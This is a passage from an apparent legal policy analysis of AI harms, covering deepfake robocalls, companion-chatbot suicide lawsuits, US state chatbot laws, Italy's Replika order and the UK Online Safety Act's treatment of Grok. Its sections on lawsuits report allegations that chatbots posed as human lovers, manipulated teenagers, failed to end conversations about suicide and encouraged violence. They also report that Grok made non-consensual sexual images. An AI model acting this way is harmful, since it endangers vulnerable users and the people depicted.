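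X's First Amendment claim against Minnesota's law was pending but on hold when FindLaw described the case, and the law was in effect for the midterms. No court has decided whether it is constitutional. It shares some of the features that led a court to strike down AB 2839, including a focus on harm to candidates, though it limits who can sue and covers only realistic fakes. The Texas offence is also open to challenge. In 2023 a Texas appeals court struck down a neighbouring subsection on misstating the source of a campaign message (TCPAWorld, *TEXAS DID IT FIRST*, 2024).

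### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. New Hampshire had no election-deepfake law at the time, so officials had to rely on existing laws.

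| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2024 | Voters receive the calls |
| 22 January 2024 | The state attorney general announces an investigation |
| 8 February 2024 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules that the 1991 telephone law covers AI voices |
| 23 May 2024 | New Hampshire charges Kramer; the FCC proposes a $6 million fine |
| 21 August 2024 | Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agrees to pay $1 million |
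| 26 September 2024 | The FCC makes Kramer's fine final |
| 13 June 2025 | A jury acquits Kramer of all state charges |

The 1991 law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The FCC only had to declare that a cloned voice is artificial, which it did eighteen days after the calls. South Korea's amended deepfake law, which was quick for legislation, took effect seven weeks after police began their crackdown on the Telegram rooms. The FCC's speed fits Pistor and Xu's prediction that a regulator with existing powers will act before lawmakers can.

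*Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) describes the ruling as a hasty effort to ban such disinformation, but the ruling covers only phone calls, whether or not they are deceptive or concern an election. A call that uses a cloned voice is unlawful without the recipient's consent even if the message is honest, while the same Biden recording posted on X would not be covered. Kramer was fined under a different statute, which bans falsified caller ID, because his calls displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair. The FCC would have had a harder case if he had used his own number.

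Only the criminal charges addressed what was wrong with the calls. Prosecutors accused Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, under laws that did not mention AI. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. The jury acquitted him but did not have to give reasons, so the verdict does not show that the old laws were unfit for a cloned voice. Minnesota's statute would have suited the facts better, because it covers sound recordings and requires intent to influence an election, though Kramer could still have told a jury that he meant the calls only as a warning. The Texas statute, the oldest of its kind, would not have applied because it covers only video.

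## Companion chatbots: harm that deepfake laws did not describe

Steven Kramer's robocalls resembled what election deepfake laws describe, because they imitated a real person and went out to the public. When a teenager talks to a companion chatbot, a conversational AI designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, the harm comes from private text that imitates no real person and is generated by the company's own product. Deepfake laws do not apply because they require an image or recording of a real person, and a notice-and-takedown rule does not help because there is no post to take down. Families and state officials therefore turned first to general American law on negligence, defective products and consumer deception. Narrow statutes on chatbots followed from 2025.

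### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app in which people talk with invented characters, including one inspired by Game of Thrones. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had previously employed the founders and later rehired them. She alleges that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app in 2023. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she also alleges that the developer designed the app to manipulate users, with a chatbot that passed itself off as a real person and even a lover.

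Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that August. Fortune (2025) reported their allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports the company's claim that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

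Both boys had long conversations with a chatbot and both died, but no court has ruled that the conversations caused either death. Causation is harder to prove here than in a deepfake case, where the image itself is the injury. Suicide usually has several causes, and American courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which relieves others of responsibility unless an exception applies.

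### How the courts applied general law

Negligence depends on whether a careful company would have acted differently. Strict product liability can apply even if the company took reasonable care. In *Complaint*, Raine and Raine allege design defects and failure to warn under both theories. They also sue for wrongful death, for the harm their son suffered before he died, and under California's unfair competition law, which San Francisco had used against nudification sites.

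In the Florida case, Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy. Conway held that Character.AI counts as a product where the claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern ideas or expressions within it. Under that distinction, a missing age check would count as a defect and the plot of a sad story as expression. It is less clear how to classify a developer's decision to tune a chatbot to claim to be human, since that design affects users through the chatbot's words.

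The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output is speech, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, so it could have raised the defence again later. She also let the claims against Google proceed over its alleged role in developing the technology. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

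FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's treatment of the First Amendment cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar suits against other media for decades. The comparison with older media is fair for a chatbot's stories, but weaker for the missing age check or for a program that adapts its replies to one child over many months.

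No higher court reviewed the ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the judge dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says they had 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News, a Missouri broadcaster. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the public did not learn whether the app was defective.

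The same legal questions now arise in San Francisco, where the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought several suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding in February 2026. By December it contained 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out strict product liability and leave the families to prove negligence. The families answer that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are defects in a product.

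One of the newest cases shows how far general law can reach. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith. His family alleges that it later acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father can bring a claim in the company's home city, although no American chatbot statute was written for a user in Lebanon.

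Other suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No jury appears to have decided any of these cases by early December 2026.

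### Nine states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general can act without waiting for a family to sue, and they can usually seek penalties for deceptive marketing without proving that a product caused a particular death. Kentucky used this power against Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) observed that other states could adapt the complaint to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws.

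Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT aggressively (Fortune, 2026). According to the privacy group EPIC, the state's requests include an order to comply with Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices, a ruling that the sale of ChatGPT is a public nuisance, and limits on collecting children's data. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), which could restrict the company before any trial.

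Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, such as the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI gave its app. The second charge is that OpenAI used children's data without proper consent. The alleged harms include suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and Iowa adds a count on the testing of autonomous agents. A narrow statute that covered all of these would be hard to draft. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

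Because the focus is on deception, OpenAI could avoid much of the marketing case for future conduct if it stopped calling ChatGPT safe and added a blunt warning, although the product might be no safer. Florida's nuisance claim and the data claims would remain. Nine state courts may also reach different answers on nearly the same facts.

Three of the states that sued in October had already passed chatbot laws. Nebraska enacted its Conversational AI Safety Act on 14 April and sued on 14 October, but the law does not take effect until July 2027. Arizona's governor had vetoed a chatbot bill, so the state's attorney general relied on general law alone.

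### New York and California define a companion

New York enacted the first of the narrow statutes as part of its budget in May 2025, twelve days before Conway's ruling. California's governor signed SB 243 that October. The table draws on the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
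| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters | Give adaptive, human-like replies and are capable of meeting a user's social needs |
| Chatbots excluded | Customer service; tools primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance; internal business tools | Bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes; game characters limited to the game; simple voice assistants |
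| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect it, and referral to crisis services | A published protocol to prevent such content, including referral to crisis services |
| Notice that it is not human | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably be misled; known minors also every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
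| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |

Character.AI easily fits both definitions, but ChatGPT is a harder case. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and ChatGPT probably meets it because it can remember a user and hold a warm conversation over many sessions. The main exclusion covers only a bot "used only for" the listed purposes, and people use ChatGPT for much else. Crowell's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, a law firm's analysis, warned that the wording could also cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless uses. An earlier draft described by the California State Assembly was even broader, since it excluded only customer service bots.

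New York's test depends on what the company meant to build and how it markets it. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is "primarily designed and marketed" for research and technical assistance, regardless of how a lonely teenager uses it. A chatbot must also have all three listed features, so one that remembers the user and discusses personal troubles but never asks an unprompted emotional question may not be covered. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* interprets the law more broadly, to cover chatbots that act as companions as well as those designed to be. No court appears to have settled the question. New York's wording gives the least clear protection to a student who begins with homework and ends up confiding in the same program, as the Habib family describes.

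SB 243's extra protections for children apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, and the law does not require an age check. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date may therefore get no reminders and no protection from sexual content.

The core duty, referral to a crisis line, may also do too little. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. On those facts, a company could argue that it had met New York's minimum requirement even though the boy died. California also requires a company's protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, but the statute does not specify how well the protocol has to work. Neither law requires a company to end a dangerous conversation or alert a parent.

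Neither law covers other alleged harms such as bad medical advice, or a chatbot encouraging a user's violence or delusions when self-harm is not also involved. The plaintiffs in the Florida State University case could not benefit from these protocols.

SB 243 makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other law, so a company that follows it can still face a negligence or product claim. Breaking it may also help a family prove negligence, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness.

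### The 2026 statutes

By June 2026, eleven states had chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). New York and California came first, followed by Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that Hawaii's bill was waiting for the governor's signature.

The newer laws cover harms and practices that the first two left out. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Washington requires protocols for eating disorders as well as suicide, and reminders for minors every hour instead of every three hours. Washington also bars manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for gifts to maintain the relationship, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.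 Oregon requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. This addresses what Garcia described more directly than a notice that the character is not human. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Washington's definition is close to California's, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes, so it leaves the same doubt about whether general assistants are covered. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoided that doubt by covering conversational AI more generally. Their laws apply to ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion, but more ordinary products also have to comply. Tennessee's approach was narrower. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. The ban took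 effect on 1 July 2026 and does not cover a character that offers comfort without claiming a licence.

Drafters of state chatbot bills have not agreed on what they are regulating. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (March 2026) identified eleven frameworks for defining chatbots in these bills. A company operating nationwide can't tell from one state's law whether its product counts as a companion in another. States disagreed about intent and body parts in their deepfake laws, but they agreed that they were regulating false images.

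### Italy's order against Replika

Italy acted earlier than any American state, under a privacy law that does not mention chatbots. On 2 February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American developer of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante cited press reports and its own tests showing that the app could give children completely unsuitable replies. It also warned of risks to emotionally fragile users. Replika had no age check and asked users only for their name, email address and gender.

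The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a legal basis for processing personal data. The authority reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract with its users because children cannot validly make one under Italian law. It did not have to prove that anyone had been hurt or define a companion. A chatbot that holds personal conversations necessarily processes personal data, so the authority did not have to decide what it was "designed" for either.

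The authority lifted the block on conditions in June 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The block had come within weeks of press reports about the app, while the fine took more than two years. The block was the part that protected users, because it applied at once.

Privacy law is still poorly suited to this harm. It let the authority ask about age checks, notices and the basis for using data, but the content of the conversations mattered only indirectly. An adult who chose to use the app after receiving a clear notice might have had much less protection, however attached he became. The order also applied to only one company in one country. Character.AI could still grow in the United States, where no general privacy law gave a national regulator the same power.

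The gap in American law was predictable, because a European regulator had publicly described the danger of companion apps to children a year before Setzer died and more than two years before New York passed its law.

### After the injury or before it

The courts addressed these harms without any new law, but more slowly than one might expect. Garcia's case settled almost fifteen months after she sued. New York's narrow statute took effect less than thirteen months after she sued, before the first court case had compensated anybody. However, a court could consider Setzer's death, while the statute applied only to later conduct. The first official action came in December 2024, two months after the suit, when Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of Character.AI.

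Litigation can still change a product before a verdict. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, a stronger measure than anything in SB 243, which the governor had signed that month. The lawsuits were probably an important reason, but regulators and Congress were pressing the company too. In September 2025 Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee about chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", and the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children the same month.

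A company can also choose to pay and change little, and its rivals need not do anything. For example, the states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023 over harm to teenagers and settled for $18 billion in August 2026. Meta agreed to stronger protections, but these did not apply to the rest of the industry, and it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. The San Francisco cases could have a wider effect if an appeals court decides that ChatGPT is a product, although that ruling would bind only California's courts.

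The statutes bind every company within their definitions before anyone is hurt, and they do not require a family to prove what caused a death. They have barely been enforced, and no penalty under the New York or California law appears to be public. A general duty that applied in advance might combine the two advantages, but only if its definition of a regulated service covered private chatbots, which was the problem in the United Kingdom. Australia instead covered companion chatbots in binding industry codes.

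New York and California are using both kinds of law. They lead a group of states investigating OpenAI, and ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York has subpoenaed documents on advertising, user engagement, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. The chatbot laws that the two states had already passed do not cover most of those subjects.

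## United Kingdom: the Online Safety Act and the chatbots it missed

The United Kingdom places a general duty on online services that applies before anyone is hurt, the kind of law that was missing in the American chatbot cases. The main duties of its Online Safety Act 2023 had been in force for nine months when users began using Grok to make images of women undressed. Ofcom could act against X within days, but it had no power to investigate the same kind of image when people made it in xAI's separate app.

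### A model from factory law

Until 1974, Britain regulated safety at work by type of workplace, with separate statutes for factories, mines, farms, and shops and offices. A committee led by Lord Robens reported in 1972 that there was too much law. It counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations. Yet several million people, including many in schools and hospitals, worked in places that none of these laws covered.

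The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gradually replaced this patchwork with a general duty. Every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing a risk against the cost and trouble of removing it. Companies that design or supply machinery for use at work owe a similar duty. Regulations and codes of practice add detail for particular hazards, but the general duty covers a new machine even before anyone has written a rule about it.

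Deaths at work fell a great deal afterwards. Official statistics record 651 employees killed in 1974, or 2.9 per 100,000, and 124 workers killed in the year to March 2025, or about 0.4 per 100,000. The later figures include self-employed people.

The Act does not explain all of that fall. Deaths were already falling before 1974, and jobs have since moved out of mining and manufacturing. British coal mines employed about a quarter of a million people in 1974, and the last deep mine closed in 2015. Manufacturing's share of jobs has fallen from about a third in 1974 to less than a tenth now. If mining were ten times as dangerous as office work and half of a town's miners took office jobs, the group's death rate would fall by 45% without either job becoming safer. Comparing death rates within single industries would be a better test of the Act's effect. The national totals are stronger evidence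 that a general duty can last for fifty years than that it saves a particular number of lives.

### From the Carnegie proposal to the Act

Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and Will Perrin, a former civil servant, modelled their 2018 and 2019 proposals for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, on the 1974 Act. They compared a social network to a workplace or a public building, arguing that the company designs and controls the space, so it should take reasonable care of the people inside. They wanted the duty to cover broad categories of harm, such as threats and emotional harm, and a regulator to judge the company's systems instead of individual posts.

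Sir Jeremy Wright was the minister responsible when the government adopted the idea in 2019. He explained his choice to a House of Lords inquiry in November 2026 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Woods and Perrin, he said, had persuaded him that the alternative, a list of dos and don'ts for platforms, would be out of date almost as soon as it was written. Ehrlich and Posner had made the same prediction about detailed rules in 1974.

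Ministers then narrowed the duty. Early versions of the bill required the largest platforms to assess the risk of content that was legal but harmful to adults, and to explain in their terms of service how they would treat it. Critics, including some Conservative MPs, argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid trouble with the regulator. In November 2022 the government dropped these duties and instead required the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter what they see. It kept the duties to protect children from some legal material.

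This departed greatly from the 1974 model, which requires employers to deal with any serious hazard, whether or not it involves a crime. An online service must protect its adult users mainly from content that is already criminal.

Two other differences affect the speed of enforcement. Under the 1974 Act, an accused employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and an inspector can stop dangerous work on the spot. Ofcom has to build the case itself, and it needs a court order before internet providers have to block a service.

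### Three kinds of service and a list of crimes

The Act covers user-to-user services, where people can encounter content that other users post or share, search services, and services that publish pornography. User-to-user and search services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it quickly once they know about it. They must also protect children from some legal content, such as material that encourages self-harm. A pornography service that is neither of these mainly has to check its users' ages. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

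The strongest illegal-content duties apply to priority offences, the crimes listed in the Act that platforms must act against proactively. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for MPs, gives terrorism, child sexual abuse and drugs offences as examples. The list also includes sharing intimate images without consent. For many other crimes with individual victims, a company has to remove the content only once it becomes aware of it.

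The duty therefore covers only the listed services and, for adults, little beyond the listed crimes. A service outside the definitions has no duty under the Act, however dangerous it is, and a regulated service has little duty to protect adults from a harm that Parliament has not made a crime. The table shows how the first limit applies to AI products. It draws on Ofcom's statement of 3 February (Ofcom, 2026) and on *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026), an analysis by a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University.

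| Product | Position under the Act | What the duties miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Part of a user-to-user service | Images that nobody can share with other users |
| An image app with no sharing and no web search, such as Atelier | Regulated only if it can produce pornography, and then only for age checks | Almost everything it makes |
| A chatbot that searches the web | A search service | Most images and text it generates without searching |
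| A site where users build chatbots for each other | A user-to-user service, according to Ofcom | Probably the private replies, according to Rei-Anderson |

Rei-Anderson's doubt about the last row matters for companion apps such as Character.AI. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom treated anything a user-made chatbot writes as user-generated content. But the Act's definition covers only content that another user may encounter on the service, and a private conversation with an invented character does not seem to qualify.

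### How the codes fill in the duty

Ofcom publishes codes of practice under the Act. A company that adopts the measures in a code counts as complying, and one that uses other measures has to show that they work. This gives companies certainty, but it also encourages them to treat the code as their whole duty.

Writing the codes took time. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, the illegal-content duties took effect in March 2025, and Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator could not measure a company's response or begin enforcement until it had a code. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) also records that Ofcom has 450 people working on online safety and has faced three lawsuits from Meta. By January 2026, Ofcom had nonetheless investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six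 fines.

Some of the Act's designers think that Ofcom has read it too cautiously. Woods told the Lords committee that the codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, objected to Ofcom's view that platforms have no obligation to scan for illegal content. He argued that the Act requires them to prevent users from encountering it. Both were defending their own work, as Wright admitted he was, but later changes to the codes give their objection some support. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament a new code on proactive technology and changes to four existing ones. According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Ofcom now recommends that relevant services look for previously unidentified child abuse images and ban users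 who generate such material.

Ofcom's research found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Wright suggested that new harms may be appearing as fast as companies deal with old ones. He may be right, but the research cannot show this because it has no comparable country or group of children without the protection.

### Grok on X and Grok on its own

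| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Reports emerge of Grok undressing people in photographs |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 3 February 2026 | Ofcom explains that it cannot investigate image creation in the standalone Grok app; the data protection regulator opens its own investigation |
| 6 February 2026 | Creating an intimate deepfake of an adult, or asking for one, becomes a crime |
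| 29 April 2026 | The Crime and Policing Act becomes law |
| 14 October 2026 | Ofcom narrows its case against X |
| 8 December 2026 | The government consults on rules for chatbots |

Under the general duty, Ofcom acted quickly. It gave X until 9 January to explain itself and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Its questions covered the whole service. Ofcom asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, updated that assessment before making significant changes, and taken appropriate steps to stop people from seeing such images. At that time, no narrow statute in the UK or the United States allowed an authority to ask a platform whether it had considered the danger before adding a feature.

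The case against X depended on a narrow offence. Ofcom could treat the fakes of adults as priority illegal content because sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made one, was already a crime. The definition of an intimate image covers genitals, buttocks and breasts that are exposed, visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. It may not cover a fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini, so X may have owed no duty over many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

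X may also have a defence that its own chatbot, rather than a user, made the images. Before the Grok incident, *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, questioned whether the output of a company's own chatbot triggers the safety duties, since the Act is about content from users. Grok's account belongs to the company. Ofcom could answer that the Act covers content a user makes with an automated tool, and that each picture began with a user's request. X's argument is weaker still once a person reposts the picture.

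X changed Grok two days after the investigation opened. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued investigating. It sent X legally binding requests for information the following week and warned that such cases typically take months. Later evidence suggests that the change was incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Reuters had found Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

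By 14 October, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the formal step that must come before any fine. It had found that some users could open pornography on X without proving their age, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children without making any findings on them and concentrated on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year.

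On 3 February, Ofcom explained that it was "currently unable" to investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app. It could only consider whether xAI kept children away from pornography. Ofcom had already fined a dedicated nudification site for inadequate age checks under the same rule, but a site could comply by admitting only adults and still turn photographs into nude images for them.

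xAI has since blocked people with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography in the Grok app. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* points out that a VPN, which disguises a user's location, defeats the block. The change may also reduce Ofcom's authority. A chatbot that cannot produce pornography, has no sharing function and does not search the web falls outside the Act completely. Grok does search the web, so some duties probably remain, but a simpler image app could leave the regulator's scope by adding a filter for explicit pictures and still sell pictures of colleagues in lingerie.

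### New offences for users and toolmakers

Parliament passed the creation offence in June 2025, six months before the Grok incident, but ministers did not bring it into force in England and Wales until 6 February 2026. The offence applies even if the maker does not intend to share the image, so it covers the man in the Atelier example, who kept his picture. It also covers asking someone else to make one, so typing a request under a woman's photograph on X is enough, whereas in American law it is unclear whether the person who typed it "published" the result.

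The offence cannot apply to images that people made in December 2025 and kept to themselves. It also did not immediately widen the platforms' duties, because creating an image was not yet a priority offence. The Crime and Policing Act adds it to the list of priority offences, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). In Britain, the two kinds of law therefore work together. Police can pursue a user who commits the new crime, and once it is on the list, Ofcom can pursue a platform that tolerates it.

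The Crime and Policing Act also requires regulated services to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, as the American TAKE IT DOWN Act does. Ministers must choose a registry, such as the one run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about known images, and may later require companies to block those images. Blocking would spare victims from reporting every copy, but a registry can do little about a new fake that a chatbot makes from the same photograph. After a conviction, a court can order the offender to delete the images. Penalties also fall more on individuals than in the United States, because a person who fails to comply with an Ofcom decision on intimate images can commit a crime.

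The most novel offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets nudification tools. The government promised a ban in December 2025, after the Children's Commissioner for England called for one that April. Descriptions of the offence differ in a way that matters for Grok. The government's factsheet refers to making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that "can generate" purported intimate images of a person. Osborne Clarke describes a program, service or electronic information "used to create" them, and says that companies as well as individuals can commit the offence.

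If capability is enough, xAI would have been exposed to prosecution in December 2025, when Grok could plainly do this and huge numbers of people were asking it to. The developer of nearly any capable image model would be exposed too, and perhaps the maker of photo-editing software with a generative fill tool. On that reading, a single filter failure could make a company criminally liable.

A purpose test would lead to the opposite result. The Act's matching offence for child abuse imagery covers only tools "made or adapted" for that use, and the government has said it will not criminalise AI developers. Under a similar test, an app advertised for undressing people in photos would be illegal, but a general chatbot like Grok would not, because xAI built it to answer questions and make all kinds of pictures. A prosecutor could argue that xAI adapted Grok when it chose to allow pornography and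 let users edit photographs of real people. xAI could reply that those are separate features with many lawful uses.

A court would probably prefer the narrower meaning. The factsheet describes the targets as "so-called 'nudification' tools", and judges usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under that reading, Parliament would have banned dedicated apps but not the product that prompted much of the public anger. Minnesota chose the wider approach, and a federal appeals court has put its law on hold.

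### The power over chatbots

The government plans to bring general chatbots under the general duty. On 16 February 2026 it promised to move quickly to close the gap, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, that lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. CMS, another law firm, called these powers broad. MPs can approve or reject such regulations but cannot normally change their wording, a limit usually justified by the need for speed.

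The government has moved fairly slowly. The power became law on 29 April, and the consultation on how to use it opened on 8 December, ten months after Ofcom explained the problem. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives a closing date of 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow that year. Under the proposals, companies would have to assess how likely their products are to generate illegal material, and then reduce that likelihood. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. A Reuters report, *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), adds that the government proposes a new category of AI services and is asking how to close the gap, not whether to.

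Rei-Anderson doubts that extending the Act will be enough, because its duties aim to limit the spread of content. A platform's risk assessment must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may be "disseminated", which makes little sense for a conversation between one person and a program. The proposed duty partly answers this objection, since it concerns what a service produces.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as illegal when a machine writes it. A fake nude is easy to classify because the law defines it by appearance and lack of consent. But encouraging suicide is a crime only if the encouragement is intentional, and a chatbot has no intention in the legal sense. Under the Act, the intention behind an automated account is judged by that of whoever controls it, and no developer wants a user to die. Unless the regulations address this, they could cover Grok's pictures well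 but the conversations in the Setzer and Raine cases badly.

The illegal-content duties would still not cover conversations that are harmful but lawful. For example, a companion chatbot that makes a lonely 14-year-old dependent on it may break no criminal law. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act may help, because it lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services or features. The government's consultation on using this power covered age limits and time limits for chatbots.

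### Who had warned of the gap

The gap was predictable from the Act's definitions, which described people sharing content or searching for it. ChatGPT had already been out for almost a year when Parliament passed them. Ofcom's letter of November 2024 explained which AI products the definitions covered, so companies could work out which ones were left out.

Shortly before the Grok incident, on 12 November 2025, an MP told the House of Commons that chatbots were prompting young people to harm or kill themselves. The minister replied that the Act covered some chatbots and that the government had commissioned work on any gaps, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. On 10 December, the online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still asking lawmakers to point out gaps, Hersey (2025) reported in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*. The warnings mostly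 concerned conversations about suicide, while the scandal that forced a decision was about pictures. But both fell into the same gap in the Act, so acting on the first warning would also have given Ofcom authority over the Grok app.

Cheshire presented Grok's nudification to MPs as a surprise, saying "it just appeared". That is fair about the particular feature, because companies do not need Ofcom's approval before releasing one, but less convincing about the general risk, because Ofcom had already fined a nudification site. A general duty relies on the company to notice a danger first, and X was better placed than Ofcom to know what Grok could do.

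### Data protection and a private claim

Another regulator could already investigate both versions of Grok. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether or not anyone shares the altered version, so it matters much less whether the image was altered on X or in the standalone app.

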